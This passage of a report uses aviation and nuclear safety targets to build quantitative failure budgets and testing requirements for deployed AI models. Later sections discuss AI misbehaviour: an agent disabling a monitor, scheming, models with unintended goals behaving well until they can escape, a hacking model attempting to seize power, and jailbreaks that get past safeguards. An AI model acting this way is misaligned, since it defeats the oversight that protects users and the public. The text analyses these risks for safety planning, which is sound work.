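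Under DO-178, approval depends on how developers build and check the software, an approach known as development assurance. The current version, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 for software whose failure could have only minor effects. At the strictest level, engineers must trace the code to written requirements and run tests in which each condition in a decision changes the outcome on its own.

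The calculated 10⁻⁹ therefore covers hardware failures but not software mistakes. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) criticizes this approach for demanding a very low failure probability and then accepting weaker evidence because nobody can prove such a low probability. But engineers still dispute whether software should have a failure probability at all.

Learned components, such as a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image, fit DO-178 poorly. The code that runs the network is short, and a few tests can exercise all of it, but the network's behavior comes from millions of weights, and no engineer can trace an individual weight to a requirement. The FAA's 2024 guidance lists no standard for such components among its related industry documents.

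Aviation regulators have begun to address learned systems. In 2024, the EU's regulator, EASA, published guidance for learned systems that assist people or work alongside them. It sets requirements for the training data and for the conditions in which the system may operate. In late 2025, EASA proposed its first formal specifications for trustworthy AI. The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates components that stop learning before approval from those that keep learning in service. The FAA plans to start with lower-risk uses. None of these documents gives an established way to show that a neural network meets 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.

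### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's analysis of the 737 MAX went wrong before anyone multiplied a probability. A new program, MCAS, pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and it relied on only one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered MCAS repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would recognize and counteract it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the failure as pilots would experience it. A false sensor reading also set off several other warnings, which divided the crew's attention.

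A failure classed as major may occur 10,000 times as often as one classed as catastrophic, and the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic doesn't apply to it. Under the rules, one sensor could therefore be enough. By the time of the second crash, the fleet had made roughly half a million flights. If these averaged two hours, the aircraft had two catastrophic failures from the same cause in about a million hours, which is 2,000 times the limit for catastrophic failures.

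FAA practice allowed this mistake. The agency doesn't consider it feasible to quantify human error. If the warning is recognizable and the task isn't too demanding, the manufacturer may assume that the crew will respond correctly, in effect 100% of the time. After the crashes, Congress told the FAA to require clearer documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times, and the 2024 guidance carries out that instruction. An AI developer makes the same kind of assumption when it classes an agent's errors as minor because a user must approve each action.

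### Goals for nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its safety goals by starting with the risk to people living near a plant. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, two official inquiries told it to say more clearly how safe a reactor should be. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes the two health objectives the agency adopted in 1986. For people near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. Their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

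Later guidance puts these objectives at 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per person per year. That implies a background risk of about 1 in 2,000 a year for fatal accidents and 1 in 500 for fatal cancer.

The risk to a neighbor depends on the wind, the evacuation and much else outside the plant, so the NRC also uses targets that engineers can calculate more easily. Severe damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. If the core is damaged, the sealed structure around the reactor, called the containment, should fail no more than one time in ten. Multiplying the two gives 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. The NRC also uses that figure as its guideline for a large early release, a major escape of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate. At that rate, a plant meets the objective for prompt deaths if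 a neighbor has no more than a 5% chance of dying in such a release.

The NRC also spent years on a target of 10⁻⁶ for any "large release", but its staff could not agree on a workable definition of one. They found that any definition would make the target several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to serve, and the NRC stopped trying to define the term in 1993. A budget for AI catastrophes could easily have the same problem, because it can't be applied until people agree on which events count.

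### Goals, not limits

A US plant can miss these goals without breaking the law, because its license depends on complying with detailed regulations. The NRC uses the goals mainly to judge whether those regulations are strict enough. In 1990, the commissioners decided that the estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001) records their instruction that the goals are not limits and describes the agency as discussing "acceptable risks, not acceptable deaths".

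The core damage target has a lower status than the health objectives. Travers (2000), in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, considered making the target a fundamental goal but advised against it because the target could be stricter than the health objectives for most plants and would in effect create a new standard. The commissioners later declined to publish any revised statement, and the 1986 version was still in effect as of August 2025.

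Recent rules give calculated risk a larger role without setting a numerical target. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024) describes how NRC staff drafted a new licensing route, Part 53, that would have made the health objectives a legal requirement for reactors using it. The commissioners rejected that requirement. The NRC unveiled the final rule on 25 March 2026 (NEI Magazine, 2026). Applicants must support their case with "comprehensive risk metrics" that the NRC finds acceptable, but they propose the metrics and targets themselves (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026). The NRC has since proposed a broader overhaul of its reactor rules that would also cover existing plants (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026).

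Britain sets both a ceiling and a goal for nuclear risk. *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan* (Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a ceiling of 10⁻⁴ large releases per reactor-year and a goal of 10⁻⁵. A plant above the ceiling must shut down, whatever the cost. Below the ceiling, the operator must keep reducing the risk, even after meeting the goal, unless it can show that the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

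Zheng and colleagues favor a similar arrangement for Japan because they think a single numerical target creates bad incentives. Japanese operators estimate core damage rates of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, so a target of 10⁻⁴ would give them no reason to improve. A target of 10⁻⁶ might lead them to adjust their analyses, perhaps unconsciously, until the result passed. A developer that sets a failure budget for its own model and also calculates whether the model meets it would face the same temptation.

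### A small risk assessment

Engineers estimate core damage rates with probabilistic risk assessment, which a US government study completed in 1975 first applied to whole reactors. They list the events that could start an accident and draw an event tree for each. The tree branches at every barrier that could stop the accident, depending on whether the barrier works.

Suppose a plant loses power from the grid once in 20 years. It has two diesel generators for such emergencies, and each has a 1% chance of failing to start. If neither starts, workers have an 80% chance of restoring power before the core overheats. If they are too late, the containment fails one time in ten. (All of these are round numbers for illustration, except the last, which is the NRC's objective.)

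If the generators failed independently, both would fail one time in 10,000. But they may share a fuel supply, a design flaw or a badly trained mechanic. The simplest way to allow for this is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures come from a cause that disables every copy at once. If one part fails with probability Q, then

P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

With β at 5%, the first term, which covers common-cause failures, is 5 × 10⁻⁴, and the second, which covers independent failures, is 0.9 × 10⁻⁴. Both generators fail together 5.9 times in 10,000, almost six times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The tree then has four outcomes.

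| After the plant loses grid power | Frequency per year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least one generator starts | 0.05 | No damage |
| Neither starts, but workers restore power in time | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | No damage |
| Workers are too late, but the containment holds | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ | Core damage |
| Workers are too late and the containment fails | 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ | Core damage and a large release |

The last two rows add up to a core damage rate of 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ a year, or about 6% of the target. A real assessment would add up many such sequences. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety supported the principle that no single issue or accident should account for more than about 10% of any target, so this one would be acceptable.

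A third generator of the same kind would hardly help. If failures were independent, adding it would make a total loss of power 100 times rarer. In the beta-factor model, the probability falls only from 5.9 to 5.0 in 10,000, because the shared causes disable all three. Adding more identical generators can never lower the probability below βQ. A different kind of backup, such as a pump that runs on steam, would help more because it would share fewer causes of failure with the generators.

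Analysts usually estimate β from records of past failures, which may not include the event that matters most. In 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid. The tsunami that followed flooded almost all of its diesel generators, and three of its reactors melted down.

### How the goal compares with the record

A core damage rate of 10⁻⁴ per year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. This target covers all causes of core damage together, so the fairer comparison is with aviation's total of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures. The nuclear target is about nine times stricter than that total, though about ten times more lenient than aviation's limit for a single failure condition. Core damage also doesn't necessarily kill anyone, because the containment may hold.

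The world has about 440 power reactors. If each exactly met the target, together they would average 0.044 core damage events a year, or about one every 23 years.

Power reactors have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years in total, so at the target rate of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year we would expect two events. There have been three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, not counting some smaller ones in early reactors. When the expected number is two, the chance of three or more is 32%, so the record is compatible with the target. It makes more sense to count Fukushima as one accident, because its three meltdowns had a common cause. Counting each meltdown separately would give five events, and the chance of five or more is only 5%.

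The record is much harder to reconcile with a rate of 10⁻⁵, at which the probability of three or more accidents would be about 0.1%. The low estimates for Japanese plants today could still be right, since Japan tightened its rules considerably after 2011 and the worldwide record includes old designs. But if all 440 reactors were at 10⁻⁵, the average wait for an accident would be about 230 years, so operating experience won't confirm such estimates any time soon.

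The accidents also raised doubts about which harms a budget should cover, since one limited to the harm that is easiest to calculate can leave out the largest part of the damage. Zheng and colleagues point out that direct health damage from radiation at Fukushima was limited, while contamination forced residents from their homes for years and did great economic and social damage. The US health objectives don't measure those losses. In 2000, NRC staff considered a goal for land contamination but advised against it because they couldn't predict the contamination well enough.

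### Targets for systems that act only in an emergency

The target for a reactor's protection system, which shuts the reactor down, is a probability of failure per demand, meaning each time the system has to act. Littlewood and Strigini give two British examples, both involving software. The protection system of Sizewell B, planned around 1990, needed a failure probability of no more than 10⁻⁷ per demand. For the UK EPR, the design now under construction at Hinkley Point C, the requirement was 10⁻⁹. They found this discouraging because the requirement had become 100 times stricter, while the ability to check it had not improved as much.

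Two different systems could together reach such a figure if their failures were independent. If each failed once in 100,000 demands, both would fail together once in 10 billion, a tenth of the 10⁻⁹ target. But under the beta-factor model, the pair would meet the target only if fewer than about 1 in 10,000 of each system's failures had a shared cause. In the coding experiments, independently written programs shared far more of their failures than that.

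Demands on a reactor's protection system are also rare. If it has to act once a year, a target of 10⁻⁷ failures per demand allows one failure in 10 million years. A monitor for an AI model would have to act far more often. If the service with 3 billion queries a day produced a dangerous output once in a million queries, its monitor would have to act 3,000 times a day. At the same failure rate, it would miss a dangerous output about once every nine years.

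When nobody can verify in advance that a system meets its requirements, Littlewood and Strigini think society can honestly deploy it with limited confidence, decline to deploy it, or openly accept a less strict requirement, at least at first. They regard the choice as a political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers shouldn't disguise by overstating the technical evidence.

### What carries over to trained models

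The top-down method carries over well to AI. A developer can set a limit on total harm and divide it among causes, as the British authority did for Concorde. The developer would need an equivalent of the 100 failure conditions, which is harder to find for a model that can do almost anything on a computer than for an aircraft with a fixed set of functions. A prudent developer would keep a large share of the budget for causes nobody has listed.

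Severity classes also let a developer tolerate thousands of trivial errors and concentrate on the few kinds that could be catastrophic. The 737 MAX case suggests that developers should assign a failure's class as if no person will step in, and give credit for human intervention only where tests have shown that people notice the failure and respond in time.

The most valuable rule may be that no single failure can be catastrophic, because applying it doesn't require a failure rate. The developer assumes that the model will eventually produce the worst output it can, and builds barriers so that this output alone can't cause a catastrophe. For example, a separate program could cap how much money an agent can spend, and the agent might have no access to the backups of a database it edits. By the FAA's standard, a second copy of the same model wouldn't count as a separate barrier, because both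 copies have the same faults in their weights. A spending cap written in ordinary code is much more likely to be independent of the model.

### What doesn't carry over

Aviation's calculation mostly doesn't apply to neural networks. Aviation engineers can calculate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ by multiplying much larger rates measured on individual parts. A neural network has no such parts, and its failures resemble software mistakes, which the engineers leave out of the calculation.

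Aircraft also operate in conditions that change slowly and that people have measured for decades. The FAA publishes probabilities that manufacturers may use without further justification, such as 4 × 10⁻⁸ per flight for a fire in the cargo compartment. Some of these figures are unreliable. For flight conditions that require a stall warning, the FAA lists both an older figure of one in 100 flights and a newer one of four in a million. AI developers have no comparable list, and their users' habits can change within weeks of a new feature.

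Neither industry's numbers cover deliberate attacks. The FAA excludes sabotage from the external events it considers, and the NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. Both agencies handle it through security measures instead. For an AI model, attacks are part of ordinary use, because some users try every day to make it misbehave. A person who finds a query that works can repeat it thousands of times and share it with others, so a failure that random queries would trigger once in a billion tries may happen almost every time once somebody knows the query that causes it.

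Finally, a fault tree requires engineers to know how the parts of a system work together. They know this about an aircraft's hydraulics, and about the permissions, monitors and backups around an AI model. But researchers can explain only some of what happens inside the model, so a fault tree for an AI service would have to show the model as a single box, with a failure rate taken from testing.

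## Derive a failure budget for a deployed model

A developer can derive a failure budget for an AI model much as the British authority did for Concorde. They choose a harm to limit and the highest yearly probability of it that they will tolerate. They divide this probability among the types of failure that could cause the harm, then divide each share by the number of exposures in a year. They can raise the resulting limits if there are barriers between a dangerous output and the harm, such as a monitor or a spending cap.

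Medical regulators use similar quantities. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration considers the chance that a device malfunctions, the chance that the malfunction harms a patient, and the number of patients exposed.

Dividing a limit in this way works even if the failures aren't independent. The chance that at least one of several failures happens is never higher than the sum of their separate chances. If the shares add up to 1% and the chance of each failure stays within its share, the total risk is therefore at most 1%.

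### The running example

Suppose the developer of the service with 3 billion queries a day wants to limit accidents above SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The developer accepts a 1% chance of such an accident each year, which means about one a century. (If ten companies each did the same, the chance of at least one accident a year among them could approach 10%.) Spread over a year's queries, the limit gives

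0.01 ÷ (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ per query

This calculation gives the whole limit to one type of failure. If the developer reserved half the limit for causes nobody has listed and divided the rest evenly among five known types, each type would get 0.1% a year, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ per query.

The number of types matters less than whether the shares add up to the total. US regulators once limited the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

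Most queries, such as a request for a soup recipe, could hardly lead to 50 deaths. Suppose that only one query in 10,000 could. The service would then receive about 110 million of these high-stakes queries a year, and the budget for each would be 9 × 10⁻¹¹. If other barriers also stopped 99 out of 100 dangerous outputs (those that would cause a catastrophe if nothing intervened), the model could produce a hundred times as many within the same budget.

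| Assumption added | Budget | Dangerous outputs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% yearly limit, 1.1 × 10¹² queries | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ per query | One a century |
| Only one query in 10,000 is high-stakes | 9 × 10⁻¹¹ per high-stakes query | One a century |
| Barriers stop 99 dangerous outputs in 100 | 9 × 10⁻⁹ per high-stakes query | One a year |

Together, the two assumptions change the target a millionfold without any change to the model. The first spreads the same number of allowed failures over fewer queries, so it helps only a developer who tests the model on high-stakes queries. The second allows more failures but relies on something else to prevent the harm.

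Shared faults need a budget per version rather than per query. The developer can set aside part of the yearly limit for them and divide it by the number of versions released each year. If that part is 0.5% and the developer releases 20 versions a year, each version can have at most a 0.025% chance of a catastrophic shared fault.

### Evidence for the two assumptions

To check the figure of one in 10,000, the developer could take a random sample of real queries and have reviewers count those that gave the model a way to cause a catastrophe. A count of 100 in a million would support the estimate. But the calculation also assumes that the other 9,999 in every 10,000 queries carry no risk. If each of those had a failure rate of 9 × 10⁻¹⁵, they would use up the yearly limit on their own.

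Nobody can be that sure from reading queries. Technical restrictions are better evidence, since a model without access to a database can't delete it, whatever the query. But restrictions don't prevent every failure, because a model without tools can still give someone dangerous instructions.

The definition of a high-stakes query also depends on the type of failure. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, uses "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could succeed if it went rogue, that is, acted against the people in charge of it. An agent could wipe a hospital's records by mistake without such an opportunity, so a count of dangerous inputs would miss that failure.

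The share of high-stakes queries will probably grow. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* argues that people will use more capable models more heavily and give them more power to act. If the share rose to one in 1,000, the failure rate allowed per high-stakes query would fall to a tenth of its previous value, even if the model and the total number of queries stayed the same.

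The developer can test the second assumption by provoking dangerous outputs and counting how many get past the barriers. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) show roughly what this would involve for cyberattacks. They estimate yearly harm by multiplying the number of attempted attacks by the chance that each succeeds and the damage per success, and compare the results with and without help from AI.

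They applied this to a model that can sometimes complete a simulated 32-step break-in to a company's network. To keep the extra damage below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access, which is close to stopping 99 attacks in 100.

Anterola and colleagues don't claim that any existing safeguards achieve this. To support such a claim, they would want to know how often identity checks accept the wrong people, how often users evade monitoring, and how well the model resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training). They would also want evidence about stolen accounts and the security of the model's weights.

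The 1.5% is rough because it depends on the researchers' own assumptions and on an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The permitted exposure would be about 7.5% at the low end of that range and 0.75% at the high end. For biological weapons, the researchers found too little evidence to support any number.

A hundredfold reduction is also large by the standards of current safety work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites a training method that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, used to reduce scheming (covert pursuit of unintended goals) from over 10% to under 1%, roughly a tenfold reduction. Two such measures would achieve a hundredfold reduction only if the second worked equally well on the cases that got past the first.

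### How much risk is tolerable

The 1% in the running example is only an illustration. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators elsewhere have used three main ways to choose a tolerable level of risk. Some look at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving, most copy limits from other industries or countries, and a few weigh costs against benefits. Maritime regulators, for example, estimated the economic benefit aviation provides for each death it causes and applied the same ratio to shipping.

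The failure budget varies widely depending on which source the limit is copied from. The table shows limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people and the budget each would imply for the service, before allowing for high-stakes queries or barriers.

| Limit on accidents with 1,000 deaths | Yearly probability | Budget per query |
|---|---|---|
| UK, transport of dangerous substances: unacceptable above | 10⁻⁴ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
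| UK, transport of dangerous substances: acceptable below | 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels: unacceptable above | 10⁻⁹ | 9 × 10⁻²² |
| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels: acceptable below | 10⁻¹¹ | 9 × 10⁻²⁴ |

The Swiss limits are 100,000 times stricter than the British ones. Even the most lenient figure in the table is 100 times stricter than the 1% in the running example, though the 1% applies to accidents with as few as 51 victims. An AI service used around the world might warrant a more lenient limit than a tunnel if it brings much larger benefits. But the maritime regulators measured benefits by company revenue, and Koessler and colleagues warn that revenue would leave out much of what AI might contribute, such as scientific discoveries.

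Regulators agree more closely on the risk to any one person, which many limit to one death per million people a year. For a service with 1.2 billion users, that would permit 1,200 deaths a year, or about one per billion queries. This budget is so much looser because a limit on individual risk does not distinguish 1,200 separate deaths from one accident that kills 1,200 people. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the distinction between individual and societal risk to the engineer Chauncey Starr, who found that the two often conflict. A developer would need separate limits for individual and societal risk.

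Some AI researchers want limits on the risk of human extinction from AI, similar to the risk limits for nuclear plants. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that the extinction risk should be far lower than the meltdown risk that regulators accept for a nuclear plant, since extinction would be so much worse. In 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark urged companies to calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligent system before they build one. He was following the example of the physicist Arthur Compton, who recalled that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb test if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million.

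Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%. Spread evenly over the decade, that is more than 1% a year, over 100 times the rate of reactor core damage that the NRC's target allows. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgment about AI as a whole, so it can't be compared directly with a budget for one model. Franzen disagrees with the emphasis on extinction and worries more about people using AI to hurt other people.

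### Comparison with human error

Another possible standard is that a model should be no more dangerous than the people whose work it does. Driving illustrates how many deaths this standard might allow. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven, which at 30 miles an hour is one death in 3.3 million hours. If each of the service's 3 billion daily queries replaced one minute of human activity as dangerous as driving, the model would do 50 million hours of it a day. Matching human drivers would then allow 15 deaths a day, or one per 200 million queries. This rate is over 500,000 times the failure rate in the first row of the running example.

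Most office work is much safer than driving, so the true human baseline for a chatbot is probably far lower. Still, more people would die if we refused to use a model that makes fewer fatal mistakes than humans do. The comparison works best for accidents with one or a few victims, because a fault in a widely used model might cause a million accidents at once, which a tired driver can't do. There is hardly any human record of accidents on that scale to use as a baseline.

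### What companies and laws define

As of late 2026, no leading AI developer appears to have published a numerical limit on the probability that its models cause a catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that companies' safety frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", but the agreement let them base those thresholds on what a model can do rather than the probability of harm.

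Most of them chose such capability thresholds. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks, for example, applies to a model that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. Google DeepMind's threshold applies when a model gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic put off defining a cyber threshold, then dropped the category in February 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues.

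*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Google DeepMind's framework 4% for setting a risk tolerance. It acknowledges that each capability threshold implies some tolerance, but says the company should state the most risk it would accept in each area, ideally as a probability and an amount of harm.

The framework that xAI published in August 2025 sets numerical limits on test results. For instance, xAI requires that a model answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons, before deployment. That limit is only a weak guide to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, which also depends on how many people ask and what they can do with the answers.

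Companies have good reasons to use capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues think that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision, whereas developers can test capabilities fairly directly. They recommend that companies first set a numerical risk limit, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on them. A company that doesn't set a limit in advance can decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.

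A company with a set limit may be tempted to underestimate the risk instead, so Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the estimate among separate assessors. For a biological attack, one might judge only whether a model helps someone acquire a pathogen, and another only whether it helps them release it. This would make it harder for any one assessor to steer the final estimate. Koessler and colleagues also think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit, since the public bears the risk.

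Lawmakers have so far defined how much harm counts as a catastrophe, but not what probability of one is acceptable. California's SB 53 covers a "foreseeable and material risk" of an accident above its threshold, but doesn't define what probability is material. New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds, which are much lower than OpenAI's. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An accident that killed 500 people would be catastrophic under SB 53 but might not count as severe under OpenAI's framework.

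SB 53 doesn't require developers to meet a common safety limit either. Anterola and colleagues point out that the law penalizes a developer for failing to follow its own framework, so a company with a vague framework has less to violate.

A federal bill drafted by Anthropic would use thresholds like SB 53's for a different purpose. The government could block a model only if it threatened harm above them, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) adds that the danger to people would have to be imminent. That condition might suit an emergency power, but it would help little against a model with a steady 1% yearly risk, because the danger would never be imminent on any given day.

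According to a summary by Mowshowitz (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls in *An Alien Mind* for international coordination to enforce "formal safety bars".

### Most failures can be repaired

Multiplying a failure rate by billions of queries may exaggerate the danger, because most bad outputs do no lasting harm. People ignore a wrong answer, restore a deleted file or cancel a payment. The ERRORQUAKE error rates imply about 9 million badly wrong answers a day. If one in a million of these caused a catastrophe, there would be about nine a day, which has not happened.

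This objection is right about ordinary errors, and the procedure can account for it by adding another barrier, which is people noticing and repairing a failure before the harm is permanent. If people did this for 999 of every 1,000 dangerous outputs that got past the other barriers, the final budget in the running example would loosen from 9 × 10⁻⁹ to 9 × 10⁻⁶ per high-stakes query. The developer would have to show that people catch and repair that many in time.

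Experience with chatbots is weak evidence of that for agents. A person usually reads a chatbot's answer before acting on it, while an agent can delete a database or transfer money within seconds. An agent could also do serious damage without a workable plan. In *Misguided power-seeking*, Taylor (2026) argues that a model could be very good at hacking but poor at judging whether a larger scheme makes sense. It might then carry out a damaging attack as part of a hopeless attempt to seize power. People would defeat the attempt but might not be able to undo the damage.

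Some failures also make later ones harder to correct. Suppose an agent switches off a monitor that normally stops 99 in 100 dangerous outputs. If nobody notices for just under four days, or 1% of the year, almost twice as many dangerous outputs will get through that year. A barrier that the model can disable therefore deserves much less credit than its test results suggest. The worst case would be a model that helps train its successor and passes on a fault, because the same failure would then affect every later version.

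### Rarely misaligned or consistently misaligned?

A budget per query makes most sense if a model behaves well almost all the time and fails on a few unusual inputs. AI safety researchers disagree about whether such failures are the main source of extreme risk. In November 2026, Rohan Subramani published a discussion of this question on the forum LessWrong, under the title *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, which includes human extinction.)

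Subramani made three claims. The first, given a probability of about 90%, was that on the vast majority of inputs, current AIs try to strike a reasonable balance between what their developers and users intend. The second, given a probability of about 80% if the first is true, was that this will remain so up to early superintelligences. This implies about a 72% chance that the first two claims are both true.

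The third claim was that even if people only ever build AIs of this kind, misaligned behavior on the remaining inputs creates a more than 10% risk of existential catastrophe. Subramani believed this but estimated a 20% chance of changing their mind within six months.

Owen Cotton-Barratt rejected the third claim and thought that most of the risk comes from AIs that consistently have large-scale goals nobody intended. But Cotton-Barratt thought rare lapses could make such AIs considerably more likely, and wondered whether they more than double the risk. Doubling is a natural threshold because half of the risk would then disappear without the lapses. Cotton-Barratt guessed, without much confidence, that the lapses less than double the risk.

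Daniel Kokotajlo responded to the first claim by asking whether it would be true of human slaves. People who work under threat may obey almost every time while wanting something quite different, and may act on what they want only when they see a chance to escape. Good behavior on the vast majority of inputs is therefore compatible with either kind of AI.

The two kinds need different budgets. If Subramani is right, the developer needs an extremely low failure rate on high-stakes queries, and better training or testing on unusual inputs could reduce the risk directly. If Cotton-Barratt is right, the chance that a version has the wrong goals matters more. In the running example, that chance would have to be at most 0.025% per version. A low failure rate on ordinary queries would be poor evidence that the limit had been met, because a model with the wrong goals might behave well until it had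 a real opportunity to act on them.

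## Work out what failure-free testing can show

The most direct way to check a failure budget is to run the model on many queries and see whether it ever fails. The queries must be a random sample of those the budget covers. Red-teaming, in which testers search for queries that make a model misbehave, is good for finding faults, but it doesn't measure how often users would run into them. Xingyu Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, compares red-teaming to driving practice, where an instructor picks the hardest maneuvers, and random sampling to a driving exam.

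The arithmetic is simplest if the tests are independent and the grader never makes a mistake. Both assumptions are doubtful, but they give the best case.

### How many tests a budget requires

If the model's true failure rate is p, it passes n independent tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). This is the compounding formula again, applied to tests rather than use. The developer wants a clean result to be unlikely if the model is over budget. They therefore choose a small probability a, such as 5%, and run enough tests that e^(−np) is no more than a. Solving for n gives

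n = ln(1/a) ÷ p

For 95% confidence, a is 0.05 and the developer needs about 3/p tests without a failure. For 99%, they need about 4.6/p. If n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) cites the same result for ordinary software, where 4.61 million tests without a failure support a failure rate of at most one in a million at 99% confidence.

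Here, 95% confidence means that a model with a failure rate above the bound would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that also depends on how plausible such a low rate was before the test.

The table applies the formula to the three budgets in the running example, at an illustrative cost of one cent per test. The last column shows how long the service takes to receive the same number of queries of the relevant kind.

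| Budget | Clean tests needed (95%) | Cost | Equivalent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10⁻⁹ per high-stakes query | 3.3 × 10⁸ | $3.3 million | 3 years |
| 9 × 10⁻¹¹ per high-stakes query | 3.3 × 10¹⁰ | $330 million | 300 years |
| 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ per query | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | $3.3 trillion | 300 years |

A large developer could run the first test and perhaps the second, but nobody could run the third. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only 54% more trials, while cutting the allowed failure rate to a tenth takes ten times as many.

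The first budget allows one dangerous output a year, so it requires three years' worth of queries. The last two allow one a century, so they require 300 years' worth. Testing only high-stakes queries saves money because the developer skips 9,999 harmless queries out of every 10,000. The $3.3 million pays for evidence about the model alone, not about the other barriers or the skipped queries.

Passing such a test is also hard. A model whose true failure rate equals the budget would fail it 95% of the time. A model would need a true failure rate about 28 times lower than the budget to have a 90% chance of passing.

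### When some tests fail

A longer test that allows a few failures is less likely than a failure-free test to reject a good model. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, gives bounds on the failure rate from such a test. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies it to harmful outputs. If x of n trials fail, the upper end of the interval is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would be just improbable enough to rule that rate out. The lower end is the rate at which x or more failures would be equally improbable.

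For a 95% interval, "improbable enough" means 2.5% at each end, so a test with no failures gives an upper bound of about 3.7/n. A developer who cares only about the upper bound can put the whole 5% there, which gives the 3/n from earlier. The next table repeats this for other numbers of failures.

| Failures | Upper bound (95%) | Tests needed for a budget of 9 × 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.3 × 10⁸ |
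| 1 | 4.7/n | 5.3 × 10⁸ |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 7.0 × 10⁸ |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 1.9 × 10⁹ |

A test that allows ten failures costs $19 million, but a model needs a failure rate only 2.4 times lower than the budgeted rate to have a 90% chance of passing.

The developer has to choose the number of allowed failures before starting. Suppose they plan a test that allows none, see one failure, and then extend the test to 5.3 × 10⁸ queries. A model exactly on budget would pass this two-stage test 7.6% of the time rather than 5%, and every further extension would increase its chance of passing.

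The interval gives little indication of whether a failure is very rare or impossible. Nazeri and colleagues sampled many answers to one prompt at two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. They saw no harmful answers at the lower temperature, so the lower end of the interval stayed at zero. At the higher temperature they saw four, and the interval jumped.

### Why debugging doesn't help

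Butler and Finelli calculated how long engineers would wait, on average, for the first failure of a flight computer that may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight, or about once in 10 billion hours.

| Copies on test | Average wait for one failure |
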